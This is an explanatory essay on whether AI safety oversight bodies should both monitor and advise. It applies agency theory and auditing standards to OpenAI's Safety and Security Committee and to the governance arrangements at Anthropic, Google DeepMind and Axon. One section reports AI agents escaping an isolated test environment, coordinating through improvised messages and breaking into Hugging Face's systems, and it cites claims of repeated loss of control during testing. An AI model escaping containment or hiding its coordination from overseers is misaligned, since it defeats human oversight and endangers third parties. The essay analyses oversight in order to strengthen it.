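# Should AI safety oversight bodies both monitor and advise?

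## What do monitoring and advising mean, and which bodies do them?

AI companies assign safety oversight to boards of directors, board committees, councils of outside experts, and employee review groups. An oversight body can check on the managers who build and release AI models (monitoring) and help them with its members' knowledge (advising). Company boards have long done both, and economists have argued for more than twenty years about whether the two jobs interfere with each other. At an AI company, the question tends to become pressing when someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

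### One release, four acts

Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it in three weeks. The model could help someone break into a computer network, so the company has added a filter that refuses such requests. The team in charge of the filter tested it only on single messages, and the team's manager suspects that a user might get through by spreading one request over twenty harmless-looking messages. She has no proof and has told nobody outside her team.

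An engineer who has built such filters elsewhere could propose a test that would settle the matter in two days and mention that the company might start with a small group of vetted customers. The engineer would be advising her, and she could accept or reject the suggestions.

Or someone could ask for her test results, notice that every test used only one message, try a few longer conversations and report the outcome to the board. This person is checking the evidence, and the board gets the report whether or not the manager likes it.

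Somebody also has to approve the release, refuse it, or approve it on the condition that the filter first passes a test on long conversations. Half a year later, an auditor could check the records to see whether the company followed its own procedure. Without needing an opinion on the filter, the auditor could establish whether the tests required by the company's policy took place and whether the manager's suspicion reached the people who approved the release.

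The engineer and the checker can both do their jobs better if the manager says what she suspects. She risks little by telling the engineer, but telling the checker may delay the launch. If the same person does both jobs, the manager has a reason to keep quiet. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) presents an economic model of this conflict, in which the manager is a chief executive and a board acts as both engineer and checker.

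### The terms

Monitoring means checking what managers do and report, on behalf of someone else, so that failures are found and somebody answers for them. Advising means giving managers knowledge or judgement that helps them decide, and leaving the decision to them. The same question can be either, depending on whom the questioner works for and where the answer goes. For example, "Have you tried long conversations?" is advice if the answer stays with the manager and monitoring if it goes to the board.

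Blocking power is the authority to stop a decision, delay it or attach conditions to it. Monitors often have this power, but a body can monitor without it or hold it without monitoring. An outside tester can report that a model's filter fails on long conversations, and the company can still release the model the next morning. Directors who vote on a two-page summary have full authority over the release without having checked anything. A monitor without blocking power may still have a good deal of influence, depending on who receives its findings. A finding has more force if it goes to directors who can dismiss the chief executive than if it goes only to the chief executive.

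Some economic research on boards uses "monitoring" to cover both checking and blocking. Adams and Ferreira, for example, use it for the board's active part in decisions, including its willingness to withhold approval and insist on change. In their model, monitoring succeeds when the board can impose the project it prefers, and the board falls back on advice when it fails to get control. Their finding that a chief executive will hold information back from a very independent board is therefore about a monitor who can overrule him. It may also apply, presumably in a weaker form, to a body that only checks and reports, but the model doesn't establish that.

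Assurance is an independent opinion, from inside or outside the company, on whether controls work and claims are true. The *Glossary Comparison* (2024) from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, defines it as a statement meant to raise stakeholders' confidence in some matter "when compared to established criteria". For an AI company, the criteria are the hard part. If its policy requires its filter to stop a stated share of attacks, including attacks spread over many messages, an auditor can test the filter and give an opinion. If the policy requires only a "robust" filter, the auditor has no clear standard to test against, and the opinion is closer to advice. The IIA also grades assurance as limited or reasonable, depending on how much checking the auditors did.

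Its definition of advisory services is stricter than everyday usage. Internal auditors who advise may help design a new process or product, train staff or lead a discussion about risks, but without giving assurance or taking over management's responsibilities. Under this definition, the manager in the example could not later cite the engineer's friendly visit as proof that the filter had passed.

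Independence is freedom from ties (pay, career, friendship, earlier work) that would make a monitor reluctant to report a problem or act on it. The IIA distinguishes it from objectivity, which it treats as an attitude of mind. Unlike an attitude, independence belongs to the monitor's position, so a company can write it into a contract or a reporting line, and an outsider can inspect it.

The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) lists five threats to a checker's judgement, and all five could apply to the release. The reviewer may own shares that will rise with the launch (self-interest). She may have defended the company's safety record in public so often that she can no longer judge it objectively (advocacy). She may have worked beside the manager for ten years (familiarity), or answer to an executive who can end her career (intimidation).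 If she helped to design the filter, she faces the self-review threat, which is that she will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work on which she now has to rely.

Advice creates a self-review threat. Once the engineer has recommended starting with vetted customers, and the company has done so, he is a poor choice to judge whether that was enough, even if he is honest. Under the ICAEW code, this threat arises even when a colleague in the same firm did the earlier work. The accountant must then remove the circumstance that creates the threat, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work, which is the only option for some threats.

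### Managing a decision and controlling it

The usual reason for having a monitor is the agency problem, which arises when someone who acts for others has different interests from theirs and knows more than they do. The manager's bonus may depend on the launch date, and she knows about the long conversations while the directors don't. Either fact alone would be tolerable, but together they allow her to make a choice that the people she acts for would reject if they knew what she knows. Directors are badly placed to find out for themselves. According to *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025), an American board ordinarily takes no part in daily operations and may rely on the information that management provides unless it sees red flags. If the manager keeps a suspicion to herself, the board has no red flag to see.

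The classic treatment of how organisations respond is by Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They divide any decision into four steps:

- initiation, in which somebody proposes what to do;
- ratification, in which somebody chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, in which somebody carries out the choice;
- monitoring, in which somebody measures how the decision makers performed and sets their rewards.

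The same people usually propose a decision and carry it out, so Fama and Jensen group initiation with implementation as decision management. Ratification and monitoring are decision control. In the release, the product team manages the decision because it proposes the launch and ships the model. The board, or whoever approves the launch and later reviews how it went, controls the decision.

They hypothesise that where the important decision makers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive separate management from control. They find this separation in large corporations, big professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, which have some form of board that can hire, fire and pay the leading managers. One person may manage some decisions and control others, as long as nobody has exclusive rights to do both for the same decision.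 Auditors apply the same idea when they recommend that the clerk who sends out the bills should not also record the customers' payments.

Advice is not among the four steps. It can feed into any of them, and Fama and Jensen do not object to board members giving it. They expect the most influential directors to be the company's own managers, because managers know the most, and they describe outside directors with expertise in law, finance or technology as a support to management. They want to separate running a decision from controlling it, so their argument gives little support to the view that advisers and monitors must be different people. But if the managers adopt whatever an adviser suggests, the adviser has in effect begun to initiate decisions, and if he also ratifies them, that separation is lost.

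The paper aims to protect the people who bear the financial risk, mostly shareholders. But if an attacker uses the model to break into someone's network, that person may own no shares and have no contract with the company. The four steps still describe the release well, but it is much harder to say on whose behalf the monitor is checking.

### The bodies

A board of directors is the only body that nearly always has the power to monitor, advise and block. Adams and Ferreira note that both the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, and the American Law Institute count advising management among a board's top five functions. In Germany and some other European countries, the law creates a two-tier board, in which a supervisory board monitors a separate management board. A board committee is a smaller group of directors that handles one subject, such as audit or pay,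 with as much authority as the full board gives it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, has authority over model releases.

An outside advisory council consists of experts who have other jobs and meet from time to time. Its members normally see what the company shows them and offer their views. An internal review group consists of employees who examine the safety evidence before a release and recommend what to do. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests the model or inspects the company's practices, under agreed terms that determine how much it sees and whether anyone else can read the results.

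The IIA's Three Lines Model, revised in July 2026, is the standard description of where internal audit sits in an organisation. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the first line as the managers who own the risks and run the controls, and the second as specialist risk staff who provide expertise, monitoring and challenge. Internal audit is the third line. It reports to the board, gives independent assurance and may advise, but makes no management decisions. In the release, the filter manager is in the first line and an internal review group would mostly belong in the second.

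| Body | Advising | Monitoring | Blocking power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board committee | Sometimes | Yes, on its subject | If the board grants it |
| Outside advisory council | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Internal review group | Yes | Yes | Varies; often it only recommends |
| Internal audit | Yes, within limits | Yes, through assurance | No |
| Outside evaluator | Sometimes | Yes, mainly by testing | Rarely |

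These are tendencies, and a company can depart from any of them in a charter or contract. A body's name is a poor guide to its powers, since a "council" may have a veto and a "committee" may have no powers at all.

Three of the six bodies (the board, the internal review group and internal audit) routinely combine the two roles, and the IIA's definition of internal audit includes both. To protect audit's independence, the IIA's *Statements of Position* require safeguards when the head of internal audit also takes on second-line duties, such as running the risk department that audit is supposed to examine. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to audit's independence from duties that the second and third lines share. This is weak evidence, because the respondents were judging their own profession and people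 tend not to notice their own bias from familiarity or self-review. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) calls the safeguards sensible but not enough to settle every concern about self-review. Protecht isn't neutral either, since it sells software to risk departments, which compete with internal audit for the same work.

### Three things that "separating the roles" can mean

People who propose separating monitoring from advising may have different arrangements in mind, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

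Different bodies can monitor and advise. The usual model is the two-tier board, which Adams and Ferreira regard as the cleanest split. In the release example, the manager would take her suspicion to an advisory council with no say over the launch, while a board committee checked the evidence. Whether this makes her more candid depends on what the council passes on, since the committee would learn what she said if it received the council's minutes.

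Monitoring and advising can also go to different people within one body. An audit department can assign some staff to advisory work and others to assurance, and Protecht reports that the IIA's 2026 statements recommend this kind of separation. This costs less than a second body and keeps the knowledge in one organisation. But the ICAEW code counts a colleague's earlier work as a source of self-review, so using different staff does not remove that threat, though it may serve as a safeguard. Board committees fall between having separate bodies and having separate staff within one body. Adams and Ferreira treat an audit committee as a partial substitute for a supervisory board, but its members also join the rest of the board in advising the chief executive.

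The same people can also do both jobs at different times. The engineer helps with the filter in spring, stops advising on a fixed date, and reviews the evidence in autumn. This helps everybody know which role he is in on a given day, but it doesn't prevent self-review, because the work he reviews in autumn is still partly his own. The manager is also unlikely to be more open with him in spring if she knows he will be checking her in autumn. A gap in time helps more when the engineer moves on to a filter he didn't work on.

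## How do AI companies divide the two roles today?

OpenAI gives the two roles to different bodies. A group of employees advises the executives on whether a model is safe, the executives decide, and a committee of directors can overrule them. Two state attorneys general have written parts of this arrangement into agreements with the company, so outsiders can read some of its terms. The arrangement began in 2024 as a committee that could only make recommendations and included the chief executive.

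### How the Safety and Security Committee got its powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. CIO Dive lists eight members: the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, the chief executive Sam Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. They had 90 days to examine the company's safeguards and suggest improvements. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) quotes OpenAI's description of the committee as "responsible for making recommendations to the full Board".

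Five of the eight members ran the company or the work under review. They knew the systems well, which is useful in an adviser, but if the board had asked them whether Altman's safeguards were good enough, Altman would have been helping to judge his own work.

OpenAI changed this in September 2024, following the committee's own recommendations. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, the retired general Paul Nakasone joined them, and Altman and the technical heads were no longer listed as members. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. It would also approve a new framework of requirements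 for launching a model.

Removing the managers solved most of the self-review problem, but it also made the committee's knowledge less direct. The chief scientist had sat on the committee, which would now learn about models from briefings by company leadership and regular technical reports. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. That could let the committee hear bad news without going through the executives, although this depends largely on who picks the representatives.

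The committee's present position dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls that corporation. An earlier plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both pressed for changes, and each agreed not to object only after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

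Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) set out these terms for the committee:

- The SSC belongs to the Foundation's board, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
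- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The chair may not be a director of the company, but he can observe all meetings of its board and board committees. He receives whatever its directors regularly receive, along with any further safety information they get.
- OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

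The second condition lets the SSC judge the company's policy as well as check compliance with it. If the policy permits a release, an auditor can only confirm that, but the SSC may decide that the policy is too weak. In the release from the previous section, the SSC could hold back the model because nobody had tested the filter on long conversations, even if the policy didn't mention them.

Fama and Jensen's framework leaves open whom a safety monitor acts for, and Delaware's involvement also gives a legal answer to that question. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", including a person whose network an attacker breaks into with OpenAI's model. This protects that person only weakly, since they cannot dismiss the committee or even find out what it decided.

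The terms on information are weaker than those on authority. The chair has a right to see what the company's directors see, so he also misses anything the managers keep from the directors. Another clause of the California memorandum may matter more, because it obliges the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this clause to borrow engineers and run its own tests, which would give it fully independent access.

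The scope of "safety and security" is less clear. Kolter takes a broad view, saying in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee deals with both weapons of mass destruction and the everyday harms of popular products, such as a chatbot that damages people's mental health. That is a lot for a few directors with other jobs to cover.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

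The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is older than the committee. OpenAI created it in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI described the group as a cross-functional advisory body that would help leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. By February 2025, according to OpenAI (2025), the group evaluated risk levels, thresholds and safeguards and made recommendations to leadership. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release, and the board can reverse it.

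Suppose the manager with the doubtful filter worked at OpenAI. Her team's test results would go to SAG, which would recommend a course to the executives, who would decide and brief the SSC. Her suspicion about long conversations would have to be passed on at each step to reach the people with the power to overrule. Although SAG is called an advisory group, she has little reason to treat it as her adviser, because it advises her superiors and may recommend delaying her launch. SAG advises the executives and monitors the product teams, so a manager may keep quiet with it just as she might with a board.

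The group's evidence may also come from a different source now. The first framework had the Preparedness team collect evidence and recommended safeguards from across the company. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved that team in 2026 and gave its duties to other groups. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so this claim still needs confirmation.

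OpenAI has described SAG's part in decisions more loosely in its recent documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, requires a written justification whenever OpenAI accepts a risk. Recommendations from SAG and outside experts inform that justification "as available and appropriate". The company's lawyers run the drafting of material changes to the framework, and the SSC oversees those changes. For European purposes, the board of an Irish subsidiary also oversees the risks.

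Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. One of its complaints is that only the older Preparedness Framework makes SAG responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. OpenAI says the two documents work together and that the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond the law. This partly answers the criticism, but the critics also point out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, so the looser account of SAG's role has the clearest legal force.

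On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. The company requires a safety review before each move, but its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC. Taken literally, this wording makes both steps optional, so a team could put a model into internal use before either body had seen the evidence. The wording could also be careless, or mean only that directors needn't look at every minor update. A blog post can't cancel the SSC's contractual right of approval. SAG's role is less secure because its authority comes from OpenAI's own policies, and OpenAI is rewriting the main one, the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the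 systems it was building.

### What reaches the directors

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, alleging that he had not been consistently candid with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). A majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). He returned after five days, and several of the directors who had opposed him left.

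Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave a fuller account in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman replied that he strongly disagreed with her recollection. By then, the new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, and nothing in Altman's conduct required his removal. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders cannot settle who was right about the facts.

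Whoever was right, the directors were poorly placed to act as monitors. They doubted their main source of information and had no good way to check it. They had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but that was their only strong remedy, and they could not make the dismissal last once the staff had sided with him. A board that can ask for its own tests or delay a single release has options to try before dismissal.

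The SSC has used its smaller powers. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. On many other occasions, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the release. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is better evidence than any charter because it concerns what the committee did, although it comes from the committee's own chair and gives no reasons for the delays. It also suggests that checking and blocking are hard to separate in practice, since a committee that won't finish its review until it sees more results delays the release even without a vote.

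The committee's known interventions all concern releases, but OpenAI's worst failure of 2026 happened during testing. In July, AI agents that the company was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the weeks before the attack from OpenAI's disclosures. In May, a team noticed that agents in separate tests were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

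The SSC's authority covers model development as well as release, so it could have intervened at any of these points if it had known about them. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

Much of the time, the managers in this case don't seem to have known about the danger, so it doesn't fit the story of a manager who hides what she knows. The software that monitors models for dangerous behaviour was not running on these evaluations. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. More candour would not have helped much, because people can't share a danger they haven't noticed. A committee with its own staff might have asked why the software was off, but the staff might equally have missed it, as OpenAI's specialists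 did.

There is no public sign that the committee has such staff. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people for grant-making and general operations, but saw no evidence of anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee may still have such staff, and the California memorandum entitles the Foundation to ask for help. The group wants OpenAI to publish how much staff, money and access the committee gets, when it has used its powers, and how it learns of incidents. The committee could also get findings from others, such as the embedded assessors OpenAI admitted to its labs in November 2026, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

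On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had signed off on OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and accountability. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation is also a defendant. The Foundation's committee was supposed to provide the oversight.

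The complaint also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that number is right, it would be useful to know how many of those incidents the SSC had heard about, and when. No court has ruled on any of these claims. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

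### An expert joins the committee

In September 2026, between the attack and the lawsuit, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US government that evaluates frontier models. In that job he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the government's experts away from the evaluations he knows best.

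His appointment also met a condition of the California memorandum, which required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, lists Christiano and Kolter as the only two such directors out of 11 and dates the appointment to about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine owe duties to both the Foundation's mission and a company with investors. To address this, the memorandum limits what directors may consider on safety questions and requires annual training for those who serve on both boards, but it still allows the nine to serve on both.

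In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but cautioned that these numbers express a personal belief and do not come from a precise model. He published this on the day he joined, which suggests he is unlikely to hold back in meetings. In the IIA's terms, that is evidence of his objectivity more than of his independence.

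He describes the SSC's job as overseeing risk management, and he hopes to provide it with "expertise and assistance". So he will probably end up both overseeing and advising, at least informally. An OpenAI researcher might well want his opinion on a new safeguard, and he could be one of the best people in the world to ask. If he then votes on whether that safeguard is good enough for a release, he will be judging something he helped to design. His earlier work at OpenAI raises the same issue to a lesser degree. He helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, but he left five years ago and has since publicly warned about the dangers of reward-based training.

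### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps its most independent body further from individual releases. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors, and the company planned for that number to grow into a majority. The trust's published powers are over who sits on the board. If the trustees thought a model unsafe, they could press the directors and eventually replace some of them, but this would be slow if the launch were three weeks away. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

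Management decides on releases. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, then shared the decision with the board and the trust. The officer also took reports from staff about possible breaches and had to notify the board of serious ones. That month Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He was therefore very well informed, but he was also monitoring his own company's work. Anthropic issued a new version of the policy in 2026, so these duties may have changed.

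Google DeepMind has relied on internal councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 names an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that may review the company's plans once a model comes close to a dangerous capability. The company can put a model that has reached one on general release only after the appropriate governance body has found the safety case adequate. Like OpenAI's SAG, the councils are internal review groups, but they have a power of approval that the SAG lacks. Their members work for the company they review, which gives them close access to the evidence but also means that their judgments could affect their careers.

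At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as at OpenAI, the filter manager's colleagues would be the first to judge her evidence. The companies differ in what happens if those colleagues get it wrong. OpenAI has a committee outside the company's management with explicit power to halt the release. At Anthropic, under the 2024 policy, the board would learn of the decision and could use its ordinary authority over the executives. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors oversee many other businesses.

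### Bodies that can only advise

OpenAI also runs councils of outside experts. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy use of AI. The company had already consulted many of them informally, for instance while developing parental controls. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that in December 2025 the company announced a Frontier Risk Council, which would have experienced security practitioners work closely with its teams. A product team has little to fear from such a council, so it can more easily show the experts an unfinished idea, but the company can also ignore their advice.

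Google's experience in 2019 shows how easily a company can dissolve an outside council. In late March, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it. The council had not yet met, so Google was not reacting to advice it disliked. The members had no independent standing, and the company could end the council with a blog post when it became a nuisance. By contrast, OpenAI would need to give California notice before weakening the SSC in any material way.

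Axon, the maker of the Taser stun gun, gave its ethics board a longer trial. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and its advice alone seemed to be enough, as Axon agreed to leave the feature out. In 2022 the company consulted the board about a small pilot of drones armed with Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop mass shootings. Facing heavy public criticism, the company paused the project, but nine board members still resigned in protest.

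Axon's board had influence while the company was willing to listen. Once it stopped listening, members could make their disagreement public by resigning, and the threat of that may have given them some influence earlier. But they can resign only once, and the company then loses its most critical advisers and can choose more agreeable ones. Resigning also works only if advisers learn about a problem in time and can discuss what they know. An expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement about an unreleased model may be able to say that she is leaving but very little about why.

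The table covers the bodies described above, with a date where an arrangement has ended or may have changed.

| Body | Role | Blocking power | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises executives; monitors product teams | No, it recommends | Internal safety teams, sometimes outside experts |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Monitors | Yes, it can halt releases and require safeguards | Briefings by leadership, contact with safety teams, papers that go to the company's board |
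| OpenAI's expert councils | Advise | No | What OpenAI shares with them |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes directors | Only indirectly, through the board | What the company and its directors report |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | Decides with the chief executive; monitors compliance | Yes | Internal teams and staff reports |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 framework) | Review safety plans and evidence | Yes, for models with dangerous capabilities | Internal teams |
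| Google's external council (2019) | Advise | No | None; it never met |
| Axon's ethics board (to 2022) | Advise | No | Consultation by the company |

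## Why does agency theory call for an independent monitor?

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the best-known statement of agency theory in economics, is about managers and shareholders. Much of its reasoning also applies to the release of an AI model, but one step fails when the harm falls on people outside the company.

### From different interests to a loss that remains

Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people (the principals) engage someone else (the agent) to act for them and make some of their decisions. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes choose what the principals would not. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), the central idea behind Jensen's work is that people want different things, and organisations have to limit the costs of the resulting conflicts.

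If a woman who owns and runs a whole company spends a dollar of its money on a grander office, she is a dollar poorer. Once she has sold 5% of the shares, the same dollar costs her 95 cents, and once she has sold half, it costs her 50. The smaller her share, the more she will spend on herself. Jensen and Meckling suspect the main problem is that she also has less reason to make an effort, for instance to learn about a new technology. At an AI company, a tedious extra test takes that kind of effort, since the manager bears the work and the delay and most of the benefit goes to others.

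This matters mainly because outside shareholders can't see everything or enforce their wishes for free. They therefore pay for monitoring, which includes audits as well as budgets, pay schemes and operating rules that control what the manager does. Jensen and Meckling call it bonding when the manager spends money to guarantee her own good behaviour, for example by promising in a contract to have her accounts audited. The damage that monitoring and bonding don't prevent is the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

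Extra monitoring stops being worthwhile when another dollar of it would save less than a dollar, so some loss nearly always remains. Jensen and Meckling object to calling that loss wasteful merely because it would disappear if monitoring were free. By the same reasoning, one missed gap in a model's filter doesn't prove that the company's oversight was badly designed.

Agency theory also explains why a manager might want somebody to check her. Suppose a company would be worth 100 with her as its only owner, but investors expect its value to fall to 90 once she sells half. They will pay 45 for their half, and hers will also be worth 45, so she bears the whole loss of 10. If an audit costing 2 would cut the loss from 10 to 3, the company would be worth 95 and she would be 5 richer, minus whatever the perks she gave up were worth to her. She therefore has a reason to hire the auditor herself.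 But investors will pay the higher price only if they believe the auditor, and they have little reason to believe an auditor she can silence.

### Why the proposer should not also approve

Fama and Jensen do not think every organisation needs to separate running a decision from controlling it. In a small firm, one person may know nearly everything that matters, so it is efficient to let her propose, approve and check her own decisions. The safeguard is that she also owns the firm, perhaps with her family or close associates, and so bears the losses from her mistakes.

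In a large company, useful knowledge is scattered among employees who own little of the company. The company wants the filter manager to design her filter and plan its launch because she knows it best, but that knowledge also allows her to make a weak test look complete. Fama and Jensen therefore want somebody else to approve and review her proposals, so the company can use her knowledge without relying on her judgement of her own work. They also prefer to give the final say to a group, because it is harder to draw several people into collusion than one.

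The people who approve decisions still need to know what is going on, so an independent monitor, in Fama and Jensen's sense, still has ties to the company. They expect a company's board to include several top managers, who know things about one another's work that outsiders don't, and to ask lower-level managers about their superiors. They also expect a chief executive to need the board's consent to fire a top manager, which protects top managers from reprisals and keeps this information coming.

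"Separation of Ownership and Control," by Fama and Jensen, predicts that nonprofits will keep insiders off their boards far more than companies do. If a company's board serves its shareholders badly, a bidder can buy the shares and replace the board, but nobody can take over a nonprofit that way. Donors would therefore have little protection if insiders and their chosen experts ran the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit's board, so by this reasoning the company was right to remove its executives from the committee in 2024.

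### When does monitoring deter?

Suppose the filter manager gains 10 by releasing on time with an incomplete test, and loses 40 if someone reports the gap to the board. If the probability of a report is *p*, her expected gain from going ahead is 10 − 40*p*. Waiting for the full test gains her zero, so she will go ahead if *p* is below 0.25 and wait if it is above.

*p* is the chance that the monitor finds the gap times the chance that it reports what it finds. All the numbers here are illustrative.

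| Monitor | Finds the gap | Reports a gap it has found | Probability of a report | Manager's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | −10 |
| Helped to design the test | 50% | 40% | 0.20 | +2 |
| Helped to design the test and searches it better | 70% | 40% | 0.28 | −1.2 |
| Independent, with poor access | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | +2 |

The independent monitor deters her by a wide margin. The monitor that helped design the test is just as good at finding the gap, but it reports too rarely to deter her, so she releases the model. If its familiarity with the test lets it find the gap more than 62.5% of the time, however, it deters her even without reporting most of what it finds. Independence alone isn't enough, because an honest independent monitor with poor access still fails to deter her.

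A company could also raise the penalty. If a report carried a penalty of 60, a probability of being reported above about 0.17 would deter her, and even the compromised monitor would be enough. But a harsher penalty also gives her more reason to hide the gap, which makes it harder to find.

A monitor might keep quiet about something it had found because of personal ties to those it monitors. Chief Justice Strine considered a similar reluctance in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a Delaware case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The court had to decide whether W.J. Rankin, a Blue Bell director, could judge impartially whether the company should sue its chief executive, Paul Kruse. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an administrative assistant in 1981 and later promoted him to chief financial officer. The Kruse family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building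 after Rankin.

A lower court had found Rankin independent enough because he had once voted differently from Kruse on whether the same person should be chief executive and chairman. Strine disagreed, because suing someone is a much more serious step than voting against him. The same is probably true of safety reviewers. A reviewer may be willing to tell an old colleague that her test is too narrow, but much less willing to tell the board that the colleague knew this and said nothing. Frank advice is therefore weak evidence that the adviser would also report a failure.

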